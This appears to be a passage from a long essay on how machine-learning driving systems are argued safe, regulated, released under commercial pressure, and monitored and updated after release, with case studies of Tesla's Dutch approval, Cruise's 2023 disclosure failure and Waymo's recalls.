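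The more serious difficulty is near the top of the argument, where Chen and colleagues replace the claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements" and add a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. Engineers can defend that side claim for a conventional brake controller, but nobody knows how to write complete requirements for a network that drives through a city, so the hardest part of the problem is now in the side claim.

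AMLAS also changes when one network controls the whole vehicle. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The network controlled the vehicle completely, so its requirements were the same as the vehicle's, such as reaching the goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions. Stage 2 therefore didn't have to translate the vehicle's requirements into separate ones for the network. This removes a step in which engineers can make mistakes, but it also removes the intermediate requirements.

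Some recent driving networks also accept instructions in ordinary language, so a passenger can cause a hazard by asking for something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two argument patterns for these cars ("VLA" stands for vision, language and action). One is for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for showing that it carries out safe ones. Engineers need both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues work out what a dangerous and a safe instruction would lead to in each of nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection.

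The example safety case is for SimLingo, a research system that uses a camera to drive in the CARLA simulator. Its context limits the claim to the simulator, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about real roads. The patterns also rely on perception. Whether "reverse" is a safe instruction depends on what is behind the car, and a network that hasn't detected a child there has no basis for rejecting the instruction.

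### Persuasion, confidence and access

The company that writes the safety case also wants to sell the car. Loba and colleagues warn that people who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, and link this bias to serious accidents in fields such as aviation. A team with a million daytime images and few night-time ones will be tempted to argue that the daytime images are enough. Loba and colleagues also say that avoiding legal liability is a main reason for having a safety argument, which could encourage a company to write the safety case for its lawyers.

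They propose developing the argument and the car together, so that missing evidence shows up while there is still time to collect it. They also note that courts will examine the argument again after a serious incident, which gives the company a reason not to overstate it. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 want engineers to search for defeaters. Both practices should help, but the company still chooses which doubts to write down. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias remains a problem.

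It is also hard to put a number on confidence in the whole argument. Suppose engineers are 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims about the pedestrian detector. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If a single mistake would make all four false together, the chance is 95%. For 150 independent claims at 99% each, the chance that all are true is 22%. Many of those claims could be false without hurting anybody, so this doesn't mean the car is probably unsafe. Nobody can measure a figure like 99% for a claim such as "the test manager is suitably qualified".

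Assurance 2.0 instead aims for a judgement that no credible new information would overturn. This is very ambitious for a car that will meet situations its makers never considered. A more modest reason to write the argument down is that a reviewer can then find its weak step, even if nobody can calculate the overall confidence. Without a written argument, the reviewer has only test reports and has to guess why the company thinks they are sufficient.

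The reviewer also needs access to the original recordings, and ideally a copy of the network to run. Someone who reads only the argument can spot a claim without evidence, but not that the labels omit people in dark clothes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of automated vehicles, warned of risks to confidential business information in its comments to the US regulator on the UN's draft rules. It also argued that third-party review does not remove the subjectivity of judging a company's processes. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited assessors check whether the evidence is authentic, which would not require publishing it. This seems a better answer to the worry about trade secrets than having no outside review.

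### Fixed tests and self-certification

In much of the world, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a model of car. Traditionally, an approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the car against fixed specifications. The European Commission (2026) still used this approach in March 2026, when it added technical specifications for automated parking that authorities must assess cars against before approving them.

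Fixed tests are objective, and anyone with a test track can repeat them. They work well for brakes, because a car that stops in 40 m on one dry road will stop in about 40 m on another. A network's success with one pedestrian dummy is weaker evidence about the next pedestrian. Even if a car stops for the dummy in 20 runs out of 20, its failure rate with that same dummy could still be as high as 14%, since a car with that failure rate would pass all 20 runs about 5% of the time (0.86^20). The manufacturer also knows the test in advance and can train the network on it.

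In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and need no federal approval before sale. The law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable so that a company can determine for itself whether its car complies. As of May 2026, no federal safety standard for automated driving existed, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulator, NHTSA, has studied how 81 existing standards apply to new designs, including automated ones (*Notice and Request for Comment*). States add their own permits for testing on public roads, and these vary.

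Self-certification lets companies introduce new technology quickly, and it doesn't force regulators to set a pass mark before anyone knows what it should be. But because there is no federal standard for automated driving to certify against, manufacturers and the states largely decide whether a driverless car is safe enough.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They apply to Level 3 and above, so Level 2 systems such as the one for which Tesla sought European approval need a different route. The main requirements are:

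- The manufacturer must run a safety management system for the whole life of the product, and auditors must check it. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises, assessors verify that the company has a safety policy with stated principles and a structure for managing safety.
- It must submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human.
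- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must monitor the cars in use and report on their safety.
- Each car must record safety-relevant data, such as when automated driving was switched on and off, and make it available for oversight.

These rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

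A "competent and careful" driver is a stricter benchmark than the average human driver, but the draft guidance lets each manufacturer explain how it applies this benchmark. Manufacturers may use a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour or a mixture, and the guidance treats no approach as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using benchmarks of different difficulty.

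The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global rules but objected that nobody can currently measure this standard. It also called the requirement that an automated car "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. The first objection is fair, because little data exists on careful drivers. But the Alliance wants to replace the absolute requirements with "unreasonable risk", which also has no numerical definition.

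The rules' legal effect depends on the country, because the forum adopted two versions with the same technical basis. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea use for type approval. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. This regulation is a template. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and must notify the UN if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

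In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object to the binding version of the rules. Unless more than a fifth of them do, this regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. Until then, no manufacturer can obtain an approval under it. UN News expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which applies to new models from July 2027 and all models from July 2028. China's representative told the UN that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. Britain will also require its own authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*).

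### What an assessor can check

| Route | Who decides before sale | What an assessor can check | What remains unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tests | An approval authority | Whether the car passes each prescribed test | Other situations, and how the company trained the network |
| US self-certification | The manufacturer | Whether a car meets the existing federal standards | How well the network drives, unless a state asks |
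| UN rules | An approval authority, in countries that use type approval | The company's processes, its choice of scenarios and data, and whether the evidence supports the claims | Hazards that neither the company nor the assessor thought of |

Under all three routes, an assessor given the files by the company can confirm that the network in the car is the version the company tested, but nobody can establish from the network's weights that it will recognise every pedestrian.

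The approval route affects whether a regulator would discover the problem of the pedestrians missing from the test labels. A fixed test might expose it, but only if the regulator had chosen to dress the dummy in dark clothes and the network happened to fail that day. Under US self-certification, no federal assessor has to look at the labels before the car goes on sale. Under the UN rules, an assessor can ask how the annotators worked and request a check of the labels against the lidar recordings. But the assessor has to know enough about machine learning to ask, and the guidance meant to help was still being revised in September 2026.

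Mutual recognition makes that assessor's skill more important. Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also apply to countries that accept another's approval, and Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Mutual recognition can therefore save the other countries much work, but a mistake by the granting authority can put the same car on the road in all of them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to harmonise the audits and require an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

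## Commercial pressure on the decision to release

By the time an assessor reads a safety case, the company has already decided that it wants to sell the product and often has a target date for release. The company receives most of the income from an early release, while other people suffer part of the harm from a mistake.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose that 40,000 drivers would each pay €100 a month for a driver-assistance feature. A month of further testing then costs the company €4 million in income. Suppose also that the extra month would have an even chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause €10 million of harm, so its expected benefit is €5 million. If €4 million is also roughly what the feature is worth to its users, society gains by waiting. But if the injured, the drivers and their insurers bear 80% of the harm, the company would give up €4 million to save €1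 million. It does better by releasing now, even if everybody who works there cares about safety. (All these figures are invented.)

A company also learns faster from customers' cars than from its own test cars. The invented system described earlier makes one dangerous error every 10 million km. The error would occur three times a day across a million customers' cars, but only about once in 200 days across 100 test cars that each drive 500 km a day. The company that releases first can therefore find and fix such errors sooner than its rivals, but its customers are exposed to them until they are fixed.

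A company that delays a release after a rival's launch can lose buyers who may not return for years. Investors also create deadlines. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the annual shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026 that he expected approval of the company's driver assistance in both the EU and China that month. After such an announcement, engineers who want more time have to argue against a date that shareholders have already heard.

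Liability, recalls and reputation discourage companies from releasing too early. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash that involved Autopilot, far more than a month's income in the example. Liability is a weaker deterrent for a Level 2 system than for a driverless taxi, because the maker of a Level 2 system can argue that the driver was responsible. Recalls deter less when a company can fix the fault with a software update, which costs little per car. A company that wants to protect its reputation has reason to prevent crashes, but also to hide the details of any that happen.

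### Tesla's application in the Netherlands

Tesla wanted European approval for Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 system, while it was trying to regain lost market share, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Tesla itself called approval key to lifting its sales in Europe, where its Chinese rival BYD had outsold it in early 2026.

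EU rules allow hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways. To use its system in cities, Tesla needed an exemption. One national authority had to grant the exemption and then propose it to the other member states. Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of Tesla's correspondence with regulators in seven European countries. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the correspondence with RDW, the Dutch regulator. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical", and that Tesla's leadership would measure the regulator's goodwill by whether it met that date. In April 2025 Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until RDW accounted for every employee's hours. It also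 objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin. A week after Tesla complained about the bill, an RDW employee invited it to suggest how the regulator could "adjust or reduce the required effort".

RDW made other concessions. Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector attending the tests in person, and RDW offered to watch some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to go too deeply into technical details and did not question the quality of Tesla's process. RDW also agreed to tell Tesla about planned tests in advance and to name the safety drivers, according to *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026). Advance notice could have let Tesla train its network for those tests, though nobody has shown that Tesla did so.

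Tesla also applied pressure in public. In November 2025 it posted that RDW had committed to approving the system the following February, and called on its supporters to contact the regulator. RDW replied that Tesla was expected to demonstrate by February that the system met the requirements, and that this date might slip. The supporters' messages would have "no influence" on the decision, according to a CNBC report that CleanTechnica (2025) quotes. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reports that one of Tesla's European policy managers apologised to an official for the emails and wrote that such emails usually did not help.

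RDW did not approve the system in February. In March, Tesla gave 10 April as the new expected date, according to Sterling (2026), and RDW approved the system in April. RDW says it had tested the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads.

The correspondence is good evidence that Tesla influenced how RDW carried out its review, but it doesn't directly show whether Tesla also influenced the verdict. Five regulation experts who read the exchanges for Reuters had concerns about RDW's impartiality, according to Claims Journal. RDW says that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of any assessment and compromises neither its independence nor its thoroughness. The missed February date supports RDW, since a regulator that simply did what Tesla asked would have met it. But a lighter review can miss a flaw even if everyone involved is honest, and outsiders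 can't tell whether this one did because the results are secret.

### A safety file the public cannot read

Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that in April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said the company could provide nothing more until the matter was settled. RDW replied that manufacturers can always request an exemption from disclosure. RDW told Reuters that it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and has withheld nothing at Tesla's request.

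RDW has published neither its test results nor its method of measuring safety. In April it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, and in June it weakened this to "at least as safe". It gave no data for either claim. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters that the authority was saying "Trust us on this". Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why details of the testing and the system's performance couldn't be public. His objection is convincing, because a pass rate for pedestrian tests reveals little about how a network works, and RDW has not explained how publishing one could expose a trade secret.

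The secrecy matters more because the figures Tesla does publish are poor. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported in June that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators statistics that independent researchers considered misleading marketing. According to Schröder, Tesla's US comparison counted crashes with its system driving only if an airbag opened, but for the general population it counted every crash that required a tow truck. Many crashes require a tow truck even though no airbag opens, so this makes human drivers look worse.

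RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data and said that it had not relied on Tesla's figures anyway (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). Norway's road authority, which has seen RDW's data, told Reuters that they are not the same as what Tesla publishes, which supports RDW's account. It has also told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do.

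### Objections from other countries

*Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU in June 2026 to reject the software unless Tesla stopped it from exceeding speed limits. Stockholm had already rejected Tesla's application to test there, partly because the company's own data indicated several remaining safety concerns, a city spokeswoman told Fortune (2025).

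The European Transport Safety Council, an advocacy group, objected to the procedure. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it warned that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one country's decision.

France objected to the system's speeding and to how it checks that the driver is paying attention. The second objection challenges RDW's central argument, that the system is safer than others because it monitors the driver strictly. In the United States, a congressman asked the federal regulator whether the monitoring works after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa (2026), *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so the films do not settle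 whether the monitoring works in Europe. Finland's authority thought the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but questioned whether drivers could safely take over after a sudden mistake.

In response to these objections, Tesla tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It also lowered the maximum by which the car may exceed a speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, this reduces the car's top speed from 75 to 55 km/h and its stopping distance from about 41 m to 24 m, assuming half a second of delay and firm braking of 7 m/s². Tesla's wish to enter the European market thus also gave regulators bargaining power. They would have less after an approval, because a restriction would then take a feature away from paying customers.

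Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval with their own. Italy is the most populous of them to have begun a rollout, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). An EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. A rejection would also cancel the national approvals. As of 5 December 2026, the committee had held two meetings without a vote and had postponed the next from 1 to 15 December. Germany supports approval, and France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour.

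### What Cruise told regulators in 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was competing with Waymo in San Francisco. In August 2023 a California regulator allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. On the evening of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her before stopping. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

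Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and published the firm's report in January 2024. Cruise staff had met officials from the city, the state and the federal regulator the day after the crash. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings meant to play the full video and let the officials see the dragging for themselves. Internet problems interfered with the playback, and nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's statements to journalists also left it out.

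The lawyers found no evidence that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive the regulators. They blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. They also said the company was preoccupied with correcting reports that its car had caused the crash. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so readers might suspect that the lawyers were lenient about intent. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

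This is strong evidence that concern for its reputation affected what Cruise disclosed, and much weaker evidence that competition with Waymo made Cruise put its cars on the road too soon. The second inference is plausible, but Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response to the crash rather than its earlier decision to expand.

The fine was minor compared with the other consequences. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, the chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. If Cruise had foreseen this, it would have had a strong financial reason to describe the dragging on the first day.

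### Competition and a fatal crash in China

In February 2025 BYD announced that it would fit driver assistance to nearly its whole range at no extra charge, down to a small car that cost 69,800 yuan (less than $10,000). Competitors that charged for such features or did not yet have them had to respond.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to data Xiaomi released, the car had been driving at 116 km/h with its navigation assistance on. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at an estimated 97 km/h. A car at 116 km/h covers 64 m in two seconds. It needs 74 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², plus 32 m for each second the driver takes to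 react. The driver, who was officially the system's backup, probably had too little time to intervene effectively.

On 16 April China's industry ministry met representatives of about 60 carmakers. It told them not to exaggerate what their systems can do or use names that suggest the car drives itself. It also restricted customer trials of unfinished versions and required approval for updates to driver-assistance functions. In September Xiaomi recalled more than 110,000 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise or warn of extreme situations.

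The restrictions on advertising and public testing suggest that the ministry saw both as risks. The crash alone does not explain its stricter approach, because Chinese regulators had already issued a notice on recalls and software updates in February. No public document shows that Xiaomi's managers released the system early to keep up with a rival. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with the managers having believed the system was ready.

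### The argument that waiting costs lives

Companies that want an early release can reply that delay kills people too. According to Schröder, Musk warned that late approval in France would lead to deaths. The most careful version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves calculated the results for 500 possible futures that differed in how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. In the long run, waiting did not save lives in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

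A small model with invented figures shows where such a result comes from. Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving, and that automated cars do 2% of all driving in the first year after release, 4% in the second, and so on. The table gives the deaths avoided over 15 years.

| Decision and what follows | Deaths avoided |
| --- | --- |
| Wait five years, then release cars that are 80% safer | 35,200 |
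| Release now at 10% safer; all cars become 80% safer from year 6 | 68,400 |
| Release now at 10% more dangerous; all cars become 80% safer from year 6 | 66,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer; the cars never improve | 9,600 |
| Release now at 10% safer; withdraw after two years and start again in year 9 at 80% safer | 18,160 |

Early release does well in the second row mainly because many automated cars are already on the road when the better software arrives. Only 1,200 of the 68,400 avoided deaths come in the first five years. The result assumes that a car sold in the first year can run the sixth year's software, which may need better sensors or a faster processor.

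In the third row, early release still looks better than waiting, even though the cars cause 1,200 additional deaths in the first five years. Those who die are not the people the later software saves, and they may be pedestrians who never chose to use the product. Nobody knows in year 1 whether the cars will become 80% safer, and if they don't, the early deaths bring no later benefit.

RAND's comparison avoids that row by assuming that the cars are already slightly safer when they go on sale. Waymo's record supports this assumption for its driverless taxis in the cities where they operate. There is no comparable public evidence for Tesla's system in Europe. The study that Tesla gave regulators in April counted honking and hard braking instead of crashes. In September the company reported 4.1 times fewer collisions than in manually driven Teslas across five European countries (Reuters' *Tesla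 touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*), but owners decide when to switch the system on, and they may do so mostly on easier roads.

According to RDW figures reported by EV Wire, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands without a "relevant" incident. At the 2025 US death rate, human drivers would average about 0.16 deaths over that distance, with an 85% chance of none. The record is encouraging evidence that serious failures aren't frequent, but it is nearly useless for judging the risk of death. Tesla reported three collisions in 7 million km away from motorways, so "relevant" presumably excludes some collisions.

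Releasing the cars to customers can help improve them, because customers' cars supply rare examples that a test fleet would take years to collect. The company still has to notice each error, retrain the network and check that the new version has not become worse at something else. It can also collect much of this data with a small fleet, or by running the network in the background while a person drives. Regulators therefore have more options than a full release or a ban, and a limited release exposes fewer people to risk while the evidence is still weak.

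Finally, a bad start must not set adoption back. In the last row of the table, a withdrawal that delays the good cars by three years, compared with waiting, halves the benefit. In the cases of Uber, Cruise and Xiaomi, a bad start did far more damage to the company responsible than to the technology. Public trust fell after Uber's fatal crash in 2018, when the American Automobile Association found that 73% of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. But people kept buying and using the technology. Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, although Cruise collapsed in between. In China, the share of new cars with combined steering and speed assistance kept rising after the Xiaomi crash.

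## Monitoring and updating products after release

Monitoring customers' cars can reveal errors that a maker could not realistically have found before release. Werling and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, the standard on harm that occurs without a fault, engineers are expected to feed what they learn back into development. The new UN rules on automated driving require such monitoring.

### From an incident to an update

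Suppose that a driver-assistance system fails to brake for a tractor towing a boat, and the driver stops the car just in time. The company could respond like this:

| Step | What happens | What the company can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | The car saves 30 seconds of sensor data because the driver braked hard | Errors after which nobody braked |
| Choose | Engineers pick this recording out of thousands of hard stops | Dangerous events that look routine |
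| Find the cause | They discover that the network labelled the boat "clear road" | A second fault, for instance in predicting the tractor's path |
| Add data | They collect and label 2,000 images of boats on trailers | Other odd loads, such as a glider |
| Retrain | They train the network on the old and new images together | Answers that used to be right and are now wrong |
| Retest | They run the new version on the test set and the original recording | Situations that neither contains |
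| Update | They install it in some cars, then in the rest | Errors too rare to appear in the first cars |
| Watch again | They count late braking for trailers | A fall in the count with another cause, such as the end of the boating season |

The first step has the most serious gap. A car can't keep everything its cameras record, so it saves a recording only when something suggests an error, such as hard braking, a collision or a disagreement between sensors. If the network fails to detect a cyclist and the car passes with 40 cm to spare, the car may not save a recording, and the company would then count the trip as a success in its figures.

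Random recordings can reveal some of these errors, but slowly. If an unnoticed dangerous error occurs once in 100,000 km and the cars average 50 km/h, reviewers would have to watch about 120,000 one-minute recordings to find one. A program can search faster by checking earlier images. When the network detects a pedestrian at 10 m, the program can trace that person back through the earlier images and determine that the network should have detected them at 50 m. This method finds late detections, but not people whom the network never detected. The company may depend on complaints from the police and other road users to find those cases.

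According to Ullrich and colleagues, once engineers know that an assumption was wrong, they can change the system or narrow the conditions in which it operates until the assumption holds again. Narrowing the conditions is quicker and leaves the network unchanged.

### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining makes earlier proofs about a network obsolete, but statistical evidence can partly survive, depending on how differently the new version behaves.

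Let r be the share of cases in which the old version fails dangerously, where a case might be one encounter with another road user. Let d be the share of cases in which the two versions behave differently. Wherever they behave alike, the new version fails only if the old one does, so these failures make up at most r of all cases. Wherever they differ, the old evidence doesn't apply, and in the worst case the new version fails every time. Therefore:

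new failure rate ≤ r + d

Suppose r is known from long experience to be 10⁻⁸, or one failure in 100 million cases, and the new version behaves differently in one case in a thousand. From the old evidence alone, we can conclude only that the new version's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻³, or about 10⁻³. This limit is 100,000 times the old failure rate, although the update changes only 0.1% of the car's behaviour.

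This is not a forecast, because most differences are harmless, such as braking a tenth of a second earlier, and the engineers made the update to improve the car. But the miles driven before the update can't show that they succeeded. Even if the two versions behaved identically in 3 million cases, the rule of three would only put d below 10⁻⁶, which is still a hundred times r.

Engineers can get a better bound by examining the cases that differ. If the new version fails in a share q of them, then:

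new failure rate ≤ r + d × q

To show that d × q is at most 10⁻⁸, they need to show that q is at most 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 randomly picked differing cases without a dangerous failure. Since only one case in a thousand differs, both versions have to process 300 million cases to produce that many. Testing the new version directly would also take 300 million cases, but computers can do nearly all of the comparison without putting anyone at risk, and people have to judge only the 300,000 differing cases.

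### Running the old and new versions side by side

The test cases that are easiest to obtain come from a library of stored scenarios, which should include every past incident. Engineers run both versions on the library and compare the results. This is a good way to check that the network now detects the boat and that no old error has returned. But the library holds only situations somebody chose to keep, and like any test set, it becomes less useful with repeated use.

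Silent running, often called shadow mode, uses live traffic instead. The old version drives the car while the new one receives the same sensor data, and the car logs the new version's decisions without acting on them. A million cars that each meet 300 other road users a day would supply 300 million cases a day. The cars need enough spare computing power to run both versions. The log shows where the versions disagree, but not what would have happened if the new one had been driving. If the new version would have pulled out at a junction where the old one waited, nobody learns how the approaching driver would have reacted.

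A staged release tests the new version on the road in a few cars before the rest of the fleet receives it. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes one dangerous error per million km, and the fleet has a million cars that each drive 30 km a day. If the company takes a week to notice the fault and withdraw the update, releasing it to every car leads to 210 errors, while releasing it to 1% of them leads to about two. However, two errors are easier to overlook than 210, so the company may need longer than a week. A fault that causes an error once in 10 million km would appear only about once a month in the first 1% of cars, and a fault that occurs only in snow might not appear until winter.

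### UN rules on software updates

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it for type approval. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record which cars it is for and assess whether it affects anything the car's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. An identification number lets an inspector check which approved software a car contains. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

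These rules make it much harder to lose track of what is installed in which car. They don't set a limit on d or prescribe how many cases to compare, so the authority still has to judge whether the tests of a retrained network are sufficient. The manufacturer also makes the first assessment, so an update that it wrongly considers irrelevant to the approval may never reach the authority. (For medical software, the US regulator can agree to certain changes in advance.)

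### The school-bus recall

No federal authority in the United States approves a car's software update before release. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the regulator, NHTSA, and remedy it. This counts as a recall even if no car goes back to a workshop. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can often finish the repair before it reports the defect. NHTSA (2025) lists a recall of 1,212 Waymo cars whose software could let them hit gates and chains. Waymo had repaired them all by 26 December 2024 and reported the recall on 12 May 2025.

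In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes its school-bus recall to a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

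Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus and then drove on, which Waymo discovered through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October a committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo rolled out the fix in stages to all 3,067 cars. By then, eight weeks after the first known event, its cars had received 12 citations and had hit nobody.

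The monitoring worked reasonably well here, but the testing before release missed the fault. The engineers had changed one part of the system, and the dangerous behaviour appeared in another. A test of the predictions alone might even have shown an improvement. To find the fault, Waymo would have had to run the whole system on enough encounters with stopped school buses. The release was about four weeks old when Waymo deployed it broadly, and the first known event came after that, so any limited use beforehand didn't expose the fault.

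The fix may have been incomplete. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported the repair complete. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replies that it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026. This suggests that the cars have improved, though violations that nobody detects don't lead to citations. NHTSA still has to determine whether the later incidents had the same cause.

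### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Waymo's cars have had more persistent trouble with roadworks on freeways, which the company opened to public rides in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases, all on three days, in which cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones closing a lane on 18 May. Such clusters are to be expected when every car runs the same software.

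Waymo said this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible aim also overrode a more important one.

Waymo used both remedies that Ullrich and colleagues describe. In May it restricted freeway driving. From 16 June it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car in them. It also gave its remote staff more scope to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Waymo then had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

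That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The June software clearly did not solve the problem, and outsiders can't tell whether it reduced the rate without the freeway mileage for each period.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) describes the two incidents that prompted the decision in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The nationwide halt that followed was the second that year to affect California, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard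 to Public Safety’*.

Replaying the spring incidents could have shown that the June software handled those particular signs and cones, but not how it would handle a line of moving patrol cars, which has neither. Testing a fix on the incidents that led to it is necessary, but it provides little evidence of how the software will handle a new kind of closure.

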